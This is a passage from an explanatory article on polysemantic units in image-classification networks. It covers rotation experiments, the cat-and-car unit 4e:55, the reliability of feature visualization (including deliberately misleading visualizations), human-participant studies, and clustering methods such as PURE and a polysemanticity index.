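2. Replace the activations f(x) with Qf(x), so that each new axis is a mixture of all 256 units.
3. Count the concepts with detectors again.

The rotated layer detected 80 per cent fewer concepts than the original, and with partial rotations the count fell further as the rotation grew. If interpretable concepts lay in most directions, the rotated layer would have detected different concepts but about as many. The drop can't be due to lost information, because a network that first undoes the rotation gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

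A rough calculation shows why mixtures do worse. The squares of the 256 weights in each mixture add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16 in size. If a unit that detects buses has an activation of 16, it raises or lowers a typical mixture by about 1, and the other 255 units contribute on the same scale. Their contributions will hide a concept that depends on one unit, unless other units also respond to it.

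Zhou, Bau and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times in a longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), using AlexNets trained on Places365 and on ImageNet. The number of detectors fell in both networks, and fell further in the Places365 network, which had more to start with. To check whether a network can learn from rotated activations, they also retrained the layers above conv5 from scratch, and reached 51.7 per cent accuracy with the rotation and 51.9 per cent without it.

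The longer version also helps reconcile the two results. It compares the best single units for five concepts with the best rotated mixtures. For most of the concepts, the unit was better on every measure. For heads, however, the images that most excited the mixture looked highly consistent, and only the score over the whole dataset showed that it was a worse detector than the unit. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at top images, a test the head mixture passes.

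The 80 per cent figure counts only concepts labelled in the dataset, so a mixture that tracks an unlabelled concept isn't counted. It compares units only with random mixtures, so it can't show that units are the best axes available. It also doesn't measure polysemanticity, because Bau and colleagues kept only the best label for each unit. A unit that detected both cats and cars would count as a detector of one of them. For example, in layer 4e of their GoogLeNet trained on Places365, unit 225 fires for horses and dogs, and unit 759 for white ellipsoids and jets. Bau and colleagues regarded these as generalizations of a concept. "Four-legged animal" fits the first unit well enough, but the second is harder to explain this way unless it responds to a pale, elongated shape.

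### Why the axes are not arbitrary

Units probably differ from mixtures because the ReLU acts on each unit separately. Suppose two units have the values 4 and −4 before the ReLU. Afterwards they have 4 and 0, and the next layer still receives the 4. If the two axes are first rotated by 45 degrees, the values become 0 and about −5.7, and the ReLU outputs 0 for both.

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested this on a small convolutional network that classified the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10 with 92 per cent accuracy. They rotated a layer's values before the ReLU, froze the result and retrained all the later layers. Retraining couldn't repair the damage, and the error was similar to that of a network whose early layers had never been trained. The apparent conflict with the 51.7 per cent that Zhou and colleagues obtained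 arises because they rotated the activations after the ReLU, where the next step is a weighted sum that can absorb the rotation. The units are therefore special to the network at the point where the ReLU acts.

A related claim is that separately trained networks learn the same units. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways an axis can be privileged. It may recur in independently trained systems, or it may match a concept that people can name. Network Dissection tests only for a match with named concepts.

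Findings on whether the same units recur across image networks seem to conflict. Brown and colleagues paired up the units of two separately trained ResNets as well as possible and found that the match did not improve as the networks became wider. At most widths, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared networks before and after rotating their axes and found that unrotated axes agree more than chance would predict, even across different architectures and training data. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, reported the same for networks with different training objectives, and also found agreement between networks and brains. Both results can hold, since units may agree better than random mixtures do and still be far from identical.

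The language models that de Varda and colleagues studied fit this description. The average correlation between matched axes of two models was 0.27 for the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but the models' own axes had the higher correlation in all 12 pairs, and axes chosen to maximize agreement matched better than either. They also make a point that applies to image classifiers: a unit that responds to several things may still favour some information more than a random mixture would, so finding polysemantic units doesn't show that the axes are arbitrary.

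### Relative to which axes and which concepts

Whether a unit counts as polysemantic therefore depends on the choice of axes and the list of concepts, as well as on the unit itself. Units are reasonable default axes for a convolutional layer because the ReLU acts on them, but a pure direction may still run between them, as in the two-unit example. Researchers usually leave the list of concepts unstated, but it is built into the way the field now uses the word "feature". The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) applies the word to any representation inside a model that corresponds to a concept people can interpret.

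The list of concepts can't be unrestricted. If we could add "cat face or car front" after looking at 4e:55, that unit would count as pure, and the same method would make any other unit pure. The concepts have to come from somewhere else, such as dataset labels or ordinary language, or they have to predict responses that nobody has yet checked, as "fur" does for 4a:143.

A list that is too short causes the opposite mistake. Olah and colleagues describe units in the early layers of InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and smooth areas on the other. They call these units high-low frequency detectors and think they help find the edges of objects in front of a blurred background. The units were confusing at first because nobody had a name for the pattern. The objects on the detailed side can be of any kind, so a researcher who had only object names to choose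 from could easily have recorded each unit as a mixture of unrelated things.

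## Could one hidden feature explain both responses?

A unit that seems to respond to several unrelated features sometimes detects only one. Unit 4a:406 of InceptionV1 fires for upward-facing curves and for curves at two other angles. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues found that the photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so the unit is better described as a detector of tilted circles.

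Cat faces and car fronts might likewise share something that nobody has noticed. Written out in steps, the argument that 4e:55 has two meanings is:

1. The unit fires strongly for cat faces and for car fronts.
2. Images optimized to excite it show parts of cats and parts of cars separately.
3. No property that cat faces and car fronts share would excite the unit by itself.
4. So the two responses have two separate causes.

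Olah and colleagues went from step 2 to the conclusion without step 3, which excludes a hidden feature. No published experiment on the unit seems to test step 3 directly. A hidden feature has to be something researchers can describe without mentioning the unit, as they can describe a tilted circle without mentioning 4a:406.

Step 1 is the hardest to dispute, because the published photographs include both cats and cars. But they don't show how strongly each excites the unit. Cammarata and colleagues use "polysemantic" for units that prefer different kinds of stimuli roughly equally. If cats typically raised 4e:55's activation to 10 and cars only to 3, many researchers would call it a cat detector with a stray response to cars.

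### What cats and cars might share

One possible shared feature is the layout of a face. A car front has two headlights on either side of a grille, much as a cat's face has two eyes on either side of a nose. *Putting Up a Big Front*, a study of how car design affects pedestrians, cites an eye-tracking experiment in which about 90 per cent of participants perceived facial features in car fronts. When asked to compare noses, participants looked mostly at the grille.

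Brain activity also reflects the resemblance between cars and faces. Kühn, Brick and colleagues (2014), in *Is This Car Looking at You?*, scanned 20 people while they looked at pictures of 50 car fronts. The participants then wrote adjectives for each car, and five raters scored how well the adjectives would fit a person. Each participant's fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, had been more active when they looked at cars they later described in more human terms.

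An image classifier may not treat cars this way. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, trained five networks of the same design on different combinations of tasks and showed them ordinary objects that look like faces. Only the network that had learned both to identify individual people and to categorize objects relied on eye-like features when it classified such objects as faces. InceptionV1 learned only to categorize, so its training resembles that of a network that did not rely on those features. The comparison is loose, since ImageNet has many classes of cats and dogs, from which a network may learn a general layout for animal faces.

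A unit could also respond to a part that the two have in common, such as a round, glossy spot, instead of the whole layout. Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024) found something similar in monkeys. In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, they recorded from face-selective sites in eight macaques while showing them 100 objects that look like faces and 100 matching objects that don't. They then shuffled the quarters of each picture, which destroys the layout but keeps the parts. The sites still responded more strongly to the face-like objects, and when the researchers showed single quarters, those containing the "eyes" accounted for most of the difference. People given the same shuffled pictures found the faces much harder to see. Someone who assumed that these cells responded to both faces and face-like objects because of their shared layout would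 have been wrong.

Some shared features may have no name. *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features* (2022) used an algorithm to evolve images that strongly excited face neurons, but people judged the images to look quite unlike real faces. The Harvard Brain Science Initiative's summary of the study, *Face Neurons Encode More Than Just Faces*, warned about "word models" of visual neurons that seem to prefer a category. *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons*, a study of 3,581 neurons in 19 neurosurgical patients, found neurons that respond to groups of different people's faces because the faces share visual features, not because the patients associate the people with each other. In artificial networks, Mu and Andreas labelled units with combinations of concepts and found some that respond to a shape without a name.

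These findings make a hidden feature possible in 4e:55 but are not evidence that it exists. One way to test a proposed feature is to check whether other things that have it also excite the unit. AISafety.info's introductory article *What are polysemantic neurons?* uses the example of "sleekness": if the unit detected it, snakes and ferrets should excite the unit too. According to the article, researchers have run experiments like this on units like 4e:55 and found only cats and cars. Neither of the original descriptions of the unit reports such a search, but ImageNet has 17 classes of snake and one of ferret, so ranking its photographs by how strongly they excite the unit is a partial test of sleekness. A snake that excited the unit as much as a cat does would have appeared near the top, but one that excited it half as much could easily have gone unnoticed.

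The cat legs in the 2020 description are stronger evidence against a single hidden feature, if the description is accurate. A furry leg has no headlights, eyes or face-like layout, and little shine. Fur could link legs to cat faces, and round glossy spots could link cat faces to cars, but neither property covers all three, so it would still take two properties to explain the unit's responses. However, nobody has published how strongly legs excite the unit.

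### How far to trust the optimized images

Step 2 uses optimized images to show what causes a unit to respond, but *Feature Visualization* acknowledged that the diversity term can add unrelated details such as eyes. When Cammarata and colleagues optimized images for curve detectors with a diversity term, they always got curves, and the ball unit 5a:9 gave only balls. The term evidently doesn't add a second subject to every unit's images, so it probably didn't add the cars in the images for 4e:55, though this is less certain for the eyes.

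Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, raised a more general doubt by building networks whose optimized images mislead. Their first method uses a small circuit of six units. One of them, E, is a classifier that distinguishes photographs from the images that arise during optimization, which it did correctly 99.49 per cent of the time. The others ensure that the visible unit, A, copies a normal unit F when the input is a photograph and a decoy unit D when it isn't. A simplified version is

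A = ReLU(F − k·(1 − E)) + ReLU(D − k·E)

where E is 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimized image, and k is a large number such as 1,000. If F is 7 and D is 3, a photograph gives 7 + 0 = 7, and an optimized image gives 0 + 3 = 3. Someone who optimizes an image for A therefore sees whatever D prefers.

Geirhos and colleagues made one unit's optimized image look like the Mona Lisa. They also shifted the optimized images for the last layer of InceptionV1 by 100 places, so that each class unit had another class's image. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. A second method, which needs no classifier, adds filters that are inactive for photographs and switch on only at the much higher activations that optimization reaches. In a ResNet-50, this gave all 512 units of one layer nearly the same optimized image without changing the network's accuracy.

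Nobody tampered with the InceptionV1 in which researchers found 4e:55, so these tricks can't explain its images. Geirhos and colleagues compared how an unmodified InceptionV1 processes photographs of a class, such as crocodiles, and the image optimized for that class unit. They measured similarity by the rank order of activations in each layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity of two photographs from the same class and 0 that of two photographs from different classes. The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In those earlier layers, the activations for the optimized crocodile image were therefore about as different from those for a crocodile photograph as the activations for a photograph of another class would be.

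4e:55 is in the seventh of the nine modules, but any image optimized for it has to pass through the earlier layers, where Geirhos and colleagues found the mismatch. The "car" in such an image may therefore reach the unit by a route that photographs of cars don't use. The experiment covered only class units, so it shows that this can happen but not that it does happen in 4e:55.

The other result is a set of proofs by Geirhos and colleagues. Suppose a researcher knows only which images excite a unit most and least, and the activation for each. Two units can match on all of these and still differ on almost every other image. For example, both might reach 10 for the same cat picture and 0 for a blank one, while a car front produces 1 in the first unit and 9 in the second. The proofs show that no method of interpreting the two images can guarantee a better prediction for new inputs than guessing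 the midpoint, here 5, every time, even if the researcher knows that a neural network computes the activations.

The proofs weaken any attempt to show from optimized images that a unit has only one meaning. They do less to weaken the evidence that 4e:55 is polysemantic, because the images suggested a second meaning and photographs confirmed that cars excite the unit. Geirhos and colleagues themselves denied that feature visualization is a dead end.

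### Tests with human participants

Step 2 also depends on people interpreting the images correctly, and two experiments measured how well they do this. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants optimized or photographic reference images for a channel of InceptionV1. Participants then picked which of two new photographs would strongly excite the channel, so guessing would be right half the time.

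The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82 per cent of the time with optimized images and 92 per cent with photographs, and they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment with 23 people gave the same ranking. Results did not differ significantly between experts and lay people, or between channels picked for clarity and channels picked at random. The reference images for the hard channels tended to differ a lot from each other, as one would expect of polysemantic units, though the researchers didn't classify the channels that way.

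The result is evidence against preferring optimized images to photographs, but the task can't show whether a participant understands why the unit responds. Someone who had seen cats and cars among the reference images for 4e:55 would choose a cat over a teapot whether the unit responded to whiskers, shine or carpets.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people understood what causes a channel to activate. They took a photograph that strongly excites a channel and made two copies, each with a 90 by 90 pixel square covered, about 16 per cent of the picture. In one copy they placed the square where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to say which copy would excite the channel more.

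| What participants saw first | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| Optimized images | 67% |
| Photographs, or other mixtures of images | 66–67% |
| No participant: always choose the copy that leaves the main object visible | 63% |

The first three rows come from online workers who passed attention checks. The two lead researchers, who knew the task well, scored only one to six points higher. Performance was good for one channel that apparently responds to yellow and black together, but near chance for many others.

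Optimized images are therefore a weak guide to what causes a typical channel's response, and no better than photographs. The averages cover channels from many layers, and a clear case may be far above average, so they don't show that optimized images mislead about 4e:55 in particular. Covering a headlight with a square also removes its shine, colour and outline together, so even a perfect score wouldn't distinguish these three.

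### Seven lines of evidence, and how many exist for 4e:55

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for the curve detectors in mixed3b, and not all of them rely on pictures. The same arguments can be applied to other neurons. The table compares what researchers have published for the curve detectors and for 4e:55.

| Evidence | Curve detectors | 4e:55 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized images | Curves, with or without a diversity term | Cats, foxes and cars |
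| Photographs | Over 800 labelled by hand, from all levels of activation | A display of exciting photographs, without counts |
| Artificial images | Curves and angles drawn at many orientations | None |
| Joint tuning | As a photograph rotates, one unit stops firing and the next starts | None |
| How the unit is built | Weights from earlier curve detectors, arranged along a curve | None |
| How later units use it | Detectors for circles, spirals and 3D curvature | None |
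| Handwritten replacement | Weights set by hand that imitate the originals | None |

The work on photographs shows how much a display of top images leaves out. Cammarata took crops from every level of activation of unit 3b:379 and, without seeing the activations, sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated images. The labels matched the activations well at high levels. But the unit fires in only 11 per cent of cases, and mostly weakly, so the team also weighted each level by how much it adds to the unit's average output. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of that total. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, partly because a closer analysis found faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

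A similar sample for 4e:55 would need labels such as "cat face", "cat leg", "car front" and "other". A large "other" group at medium activations would be the most informative result. If that group were full of shiny objects such as kettles and chrome taps, shine would become a serious candidate for the hidden feature.

Artificial images can separate properties that usually occur together in photographs. Cammarata and colleagues drew curves at many orientations and radii, and the best of these raised a unit's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average. They then drew angles to check whether the units respond to any shape with the right orientation. The units responded less to angles, but their responses grew as the researchers rounded the corner into a curve. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) repeated the drawn-curve test on directions as well as units, and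 found directions that fill gaps between the orientations the units cover. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* applies the same approach to the units of that name. "Edge of an object" is the wrong description of these units because they also fire at changes of detail where no object has an edge.

For 4e:55, the equivalent of rounding an angle would be a series of pictures that gradually turn a cat's face into a car's front. If the unit responds to a layout that both share, its activations for the cat, the halfway picture and the car might be, to use made-up numbers, 10, 9 and 8, because the layout survives throughout. If it responds to two separate features, they might be 10, 3 and 8. But the halfway picture is unlike anything in the training set, and Cammarata and colleagues found that barely visible changes to a drawn curve can shift a unit's activation by several standard deviations. A dip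 in the middle would therefore be convincing only if it appeared across many such series.

Joint tuning is hard to extend to 4e:55, because the unit belongs to no known family of units that detect rotated versions of the same thing. Replacing it with a handwritten version would also take a lot of work. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a small network by hand and got units that approximate the natural curve detectors across a range of radii and orientations. Doing this for 4e:55, which is in the seventh module, would mean writing detectors for whiskers and grilles first.

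The remaining evidence is the weights into and out of the unit, which anyone with a copy of the network can examine. Outgoing weights matter because a unit's inputs alone don't show its role. Geirhos and colleagues describe a 1988 study of a small network in which some units looked like edge detectors, but their outgoing connections showed that they helped judge whether a shaded surface was convex or concave. If 4e:55 excited both cat detectors and car detectors among the later units, the network would be using both meanings.

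The case for 4e:55 doesn't need all seven, since one clear second stimulus is enough. But the claim that the two stimuli share nothing also covers everything that hasn't been tried, and there is little evidence for it.

### A test that would separate the explanations

The most direct test of step 3 is to remove the candidate features one at a time. An experimenter could take 100 close crops of cat faces and 100 of car fronts that excite the unit, then make three altered copies of each, one with the highlights painted matt, one in grey, and one with a soft round mask that hides the outline. They would then record the unit's average activation for each set. The numbers below are invented to show the pattern, with the cat average first and the car average second.

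| Edit | If the unit detects shine | If it detects a shared outline | If cats and cars are separate causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 8 | 10, 8 | 10, 8 |
| Highlights painted matt | 2, 2 | 9, 7 | 9, 3 |
| Colour removed | 9, 7 | 9, 7 | 9, 7 |
| Outline hidden | 9, 7 | 2, 2 | 6, 7 |

If both responses have a single shared cause, an edit that removes it should greatly reduce the response to both animals and cars, whereas if the causes are separate, an edit can reduce one response much more than the other. In the last column, matt paint reduces the activation for cats by a tenth and for cars by more than half, as one would expect if the unit responds to whiskers in cats and gloss in cars. Removing colour doesn't distinguish the three explanations, but if it brought both averages down to 2, a shared colour would become the best candidate.

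The reverse test is to show the feature by itself. A polished kettle is shiny but has no whiskers or grille. If shine causes both responses, the kettle should excite the unit about as much as a car does, but if cats and cars are separate causes, the kettle should excite it very little.

Editing a photograph can leave smudges that weaken any unit's response, so the same edits should also be tested on a unit with a well-understood meaning, such as the ball detector. Recording the values before the ReLU, as Cammarata and colleagues did, would also help, since the ReLU outputs zero both when a unit falls just short of activating and when it is strongly inhibited. A mixed result, such as 5 for cats and 4 for cars after the matt paint, would suggest that shine contributes to both responses without fully explaining either. Nobody seems to have published such a test for 4e:55, though researchers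 have swapped patches between images for units in ResNet-50.

A second check uses the weights and requires no editing. If we ignore an intermediate step inside the Inception module, the unit's value before the ReLU is the sum of the contributions from the mixed4d units and a bias. Suppose that for a cat, a whisker unit contributes 6, a cat-eye unit 5 and the bias −1, for a total of 10, and that for a car, a grille unit contributes 5, a headlight unit 4 and the bias −1, for a total of 8. No mixed4d unit contributes to both totals, as we would expect if the two responses had separate causes. If one mixed4d unit supplied most of both totals, a shared feature would look more likely. But that unit could itself be polysemantic, since such units already appear in mixed4d, and the researcher would then have to examine its inputs from the layer below in the same way.

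## Sorting a unit's strongest images into groups

Nobody could examine every unit in a layer as closely as researchers have examined 4e:55. ResNet-50 has 2,048 units in its last group of blocks alone. Several teams have therefore automated the search for second meanings, usually in four steps:

1. Run a set of photographs through the network and keep the 50 or 100 that excite the unit most.
2. Turn each photograph into a vector, a list of numbers that gives the position of a point in space.
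3. Run a clustering algorithm, which sorts the points into groups of near neighbours.
4. Compare the distances between the groups with the distances inside them.

If the groups are far apart, the unit may be polysemantic. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), a method for labelling units, still uses this approach. For units in ResNet-50's penultimate layer, just before the class scores, it clusters the strongest images and looks for names for each cluster separately.

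### A four-image example

Suppose that step 2 turns each photograph into just two numbers, and that we have the four strongest images of two made-up units.

| Unit | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and cars | Cat (0, 0) | Cat (0, 5) | Car (12, 0) | Car (12, 5) |
| Dog heads | Facing left (0, 0) | Facing left (0, 3) | Facing right (4, 0) | Facing right (4, 3) |

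For the first unit, the two cat images are 5 apart, and so are the two car images. The four distances between a cat image and a car image are 12, 12, 13 and 13. The average distance is 5 within groups and 12.5 between them, a difference of 7.5. For the dog-head unit, the averages are 3 and 4.5, a difference of only 1.5.

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, used this difference as a measure of how polysemantic a unit is. If Dᵢⱼ is the distance between images i and j, their score is

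score = (average Dᵢⱼ over pairs in different groups) − (average Dᵢⱼ over pairs in the same group)

The dog-head unit has a positive score even though it is pure. The clustering algorithm, k-means, places a chosen number of centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. If a researcher asks for two groups, k-means returns two, whether or not the points fall into two clumps. Only the size of the gap between the groups is therefore evidence of two meanings, and the arithmetic doesn't determine how large the gap must be.

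The result also depends on how step 2 makes the vectors. If the vectors mostly recorded which way the animal or object faces, dogs facing different ways would be far apart, and a cat facing left would be next to a car facing left. The methods below differ mainly in how they make the vectors.

### Clustering the activations of the whole layer

O'Mahony and colleagues used the activations of the unit's own layer. They studied Mixed 7b, a layer with 2,048 channels near the end of InceptionV3, using 130 random training images from each ImageNet class. They averaged each channel's activation map, which gave a vector of 2,048 numbers per image. They then took the 100 images with the highest average for the unit being studied.

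The method determines the number of groups by starting with every image on its own and repeatedly merging the two closest groups until the next merger would exceed a chosen distance, which was 15 for the main examples. It then runs k-means with that number of groups, discards images that don't closely resemble the rest of their group, and drops any group with fewer than five images.

Unit 5 responded most to peacocks and vans, and unit 27 to rolls of toilet paper and the faces of one breed of dog. Unit 35 responded to apples and to sports fields. The strongest images for other units formed a single group, such as images with dark backgrounds for unit 13 and elliptical shapes of many kinds for unit 16.

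The groups look cleaner than the raw images. Unit 35 had a third group of three images with a net-like pattern, but it was dropped for having fewer than five images, and only 52 of the unit's 100 images were left. Discarding images is reasonable for finding clear examples of each meaning, but the description "apples and sports fields" covers only about half of the images that most excite the unit.

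The merging distance also affects how many meanings a unit appears to have. Unit 1 responds to underwater scenes. At distances between about 14 and 17, its images form two groups, one of scenes such as coral and one of scuba divers. Above 17, they form one group. Nguyen and colleagues had found the same ambiguity in AlexNet's underwater unit, and O'Mahony and colleagues suspected that Unit 1's two groups were facets of one idea. Unit 35, by contrast, keeps two groups at any distance from about 16 to 28. The range of distances over which a split lasts is probably a better guide to how many meanings a unit has than the number of groups at any one distance, although O'Mahony and colleagues didn't turn this range into a score.

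O'Mahony and colleagues then averaged the vectors in each group to get a direction for each meaning. For unit 35, the images furthest along one direction showed apples, and those furthest along the other showed sports fields. Optimized images for the unit itself were hard to interpret, but the one for the apple direction had round shapes with a hollow where a stalk would be, and the one for the sports direction had large green squares. Eight people, three of them experts, also tried to pick out the image that didn't belong among images from one direction, and they made no mistakes on the four questions of this kind.

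This is good evidence that the layer as a whole can tell apples from sports fields, but weaker evidence about unit 35. The average activation for a few dozen photographs of apples would probably point towards more apples whichever unit the researchers had started from. Green is also an obvious candidate for a feature that apples and sports fields share, since the apple class in ImageNet is Granny Smith, a green variety, and playing fields are green. The team didn't check whether the unit just responds to a certain green. A shared feature is much harder to find for a peacock and a van.

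Ranking the images by average activation may also have influenced the results. A small stimulus that excites a unit strongly at one position hardly raises the average over the whole map, so the ranking favours stimuli that fill the picture, such as a sports field, the sea or a dark background.

### Clustering what the layer below contributed

A whole layer's activations reflect everything in the photograph, including things unrelated to the unit. In Dreyer and colleagues' example, unit 1028 responds to vegetation on the horizon. Some of its strongest images also contain airplanes or boats, which makes their activation vectors less similar even though the unit is responding to the same thing each time.

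Dreyer and colleagues avoided this by recording how much each unit in the layer below contributed to the unit's activation. This is the calculation on the weights of 4e:55 described above, done automatically for 100 images. The contribution of lower unit i to unit k is

Rᵢ = Aᵢ · ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

where Aᵢ is the activation of the lower unit and the second factor is how much Aₖ would rise if Aᵢ rose slightly. In the simplest case, that factor is the weight between the two units. Here are made-up numbers for two photographs of a horizon with shrubs, only one of which has an airplane in the sky:

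| Lower unit | Weight to the unit | Activation, with airplane | Activation, without | Contribution, with airplane | Contribution, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foliage | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Horizon line | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Airplane | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two lists of activations are 9 apart, but the lists of contributions are identical. In the earlier example for 4e:55, the cat and the car activated the unit through different lower units, and their lists of contributions are about 10 apart.

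Dreyer and colleagues applied this to the penultimate layers of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. For each unit, they took the 100 images with the highest activation at any one position and clustered the contributions with k-means, usually into two groups. They treated each group as a "virtual" unit, without changing the network itself. They assigned a new image to the virtual unit whose contributions were most similar to its own.

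To find candidates, they needed a measure of image similarity that didn't depend on the network under study. They cropped each photograph to the part that had excited the unit and passed the crops through CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP gives similar vectors to pictures with similar content. They then computed the score from the four-image example on these vectors. A few hundred of the 2,048 units in ResNet-50 had a noticeably larger gap than the rest.

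The clearest case is unit 1929, which has one group of lipstick images and one of wild boar. Unit 696 has one group of dog faces and one that Dreyer and colleagues describe as text or horizontal lines. Unit 1381 responds to printed letters and orcas, and unit 915 to badgers and to the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. By contrast, unit 1498 responds to lines and unit 712 to the structure of coral, and splitting their images in two gives groups that look much alike. Some units fit neither pattern. Unit 1177, for example, seems to have three meanings, so splitting its images into two groups is only a slight improvement.

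Dreyer and colleagues compared their groups, which were based on contributions, with groups made by clustering activations, as O'Mahony and colleagues had proposed. In CLIP's embedding space, images within a contribution-based group were more alike and the groups were further apart. This held in all three networks and for two to five groups. The contribution-based groups came close to those obtained by clustering the crops with DINOv2, a large image model from Meta, which served as a near-ideal visual sorting. Images that were close in CLIP's space were also more often close in their contributions than in their activations.

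Clustering by contributions works better partly because of how activations group images when many of a unit's strongest images come from one class. Activations tend to put that class in one group and everything else in the other. This happened with unit 143, which had many images of custard apples, and unit 385, which had many of shoji, the Japanese paper screen. But the lacewings among unit 614's strongest images looked so alike that they skewed both kinds of clustering.

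A more serious doubt is that CLIP may separate images that activate a unit for the same reason. Unit 271 seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in toy windmills and in dogs' ears. CLIP puts the windmills in one group and the dogs in the other, so the unit appears to have two meanings when it may have only one. Dreyer and colleagues pointed out this case themselves, and asked whether the method should separate images that look different to people or images that differ for the network. They had not tested their results on human judges.

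Contributions more closely reflect what the network does, but they don't show whether two causes are related either. For example, the left-facing and right-facing pathways of InceptionV1's dog-head detector would form two groups as well separated as those for cats and cars.

### Unit 1506

Unit 1506 in ResNet-50 is a harder case. Dreyer and colleagues present it, like the lipstick and boar unit, as a polysemantic unit that their method splits, but they describe its two groups as more related. One group shows white spots on dark, round objects, and the other shows white spots on birds' wings.

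Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, cite the same unit as an example of how confusing single units can be. They say it fires for clock faces, tall birds that walk on the ground, and combination locks. These objects have no apparent connection in their description, but Dreyer and colleagues name a pattern that the objects share. The two descriptions are compatible, since a combination lock has a dark dial with white marks, as do some clocks, and a bird may have pale spots on dark wings.

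If Dreyer and colleagues are right about the spots, the unit resembles 4a:143, the fur unit that also responded to a spoon, and "white spots on a dark surface" would cover all its responses. In that case, ImageNet photographs of dominoes, dark fabric with white dots and the night sky should all excite the unit. If only dials and birds do, two separate meanings would be the better explanation. Nobody seems to have published this test.

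Solinsky and Pakhomov also describe unit 696 by the objects it responds to, hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers. The "horizontal lines" in the first description could well be rows of hedge, and *PURE* opens with a drawing of a unit that it splits into "hairy dog" and "maze", so both accounts may refer to the same photographs. The disagreement matters less here, because terriers have little in common with either lines or mazes.

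The same question applies to most of the units that clustering has found. The last column of the table below lists possible shared features, none of which the researchers tested.

| Network and unit | First group | Second group | A feature that might cover both |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3, 5 | Peacocks | Vans | None obvious |
| InceptionV3, 27 | Toilet paper rolls | Faces of one dog breed | A soft, pale surface, if the dogs are pale |
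| InceptionV3, 35 | Apples | Sports fields | Green |
| ResNet-50, 1929 | Lipstick | Wild boar | None obvious |
| ResNet-50, 696 | Dog faces | Text, lines or mazes | None obvious |
| ResNet-50, 1381 | Printed letters | Orcas | Sharp contrast of black and white |
| ResNet-50, 915 | Badgers | Ketchup and mustard on hot dogs | Stripes |
| ResNet-50, 1506 | Clocks, locks and other dark, round objects | Birds' wings | White spots on a dark surface |

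Anyone who knows what the two groups show can usually think of something that links them, so a plausible link in the last column is only a reason to run the test. Still, the table suggests that for some units, clustering separates images that show different things but excite the unit through similar features.

### An index made of three scores

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to guard against accidental and meaningless groups by requiring three kinds of evidence. For each unit in layer3 and layer4 of ResNet-50, they took the 50 image patches from the smaller Tiny-ImageNet dataset that excited it most, turned them into vectors with CLIP, and computed three scores.

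- S measures how well the patches fall into groups. For each patch, let a be its average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The patch's value is (b − a)/max(a, b), and S is the average over all patches. In the four-image example, S is 0.6 for the cat-and-car unit and 0.33 for the dog-head unit. Gupta and Kumar tried two, three, four and five groups and kept the number with the highest S.
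- Q measures how well the groups match the class labels of the photographs. It is 0 if the groups have nothing to do with the labels and 1 if they match exactly.
- D measures how easily the groups can have names. Gupta and Kumar averaged the vectors in each group, compared the average with 1,602 short phrases, and subtracted the similarity of the second-best phrase from that of the best. D is the average of this difference over the groups.

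Each score can be above zero by luck, so Gupta and Kumar compared it with the values from 20 randomized versions of the data. If X is the score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the randomized values, the calibrated score is

X̂ = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = (X − μ)/σ

A score at the level of chance becomes 0.5, and a score far above it approaches 1. The polysemanticity index, or PSI, is the product

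PSI = Ŝ · Q̂ · D̂

A unit at chance on all three has an index of 0.125. If S and Q are each three standard deviations above chance but D is at chance, the index is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.45. If D is also three standard deviations above chance, the index rises to 0.86. Gupta and Kumar chose a product because they wanted only units with all three kinds of evidence to score high. Units in layer4 scored higher than those in layer3.

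Channel 1680 in layer4 is the paper's example of a high index. About 54% of its strongest patches show vertical, column-like structures, and the other 46% show backgrounds of foliage. Channel 1721 responds consistently to dog faces. Its patches form small groups by pose, but D is low, which keeps the index low. This is correct for a multifaceted unit, and an improvement on scores that measure only distance.

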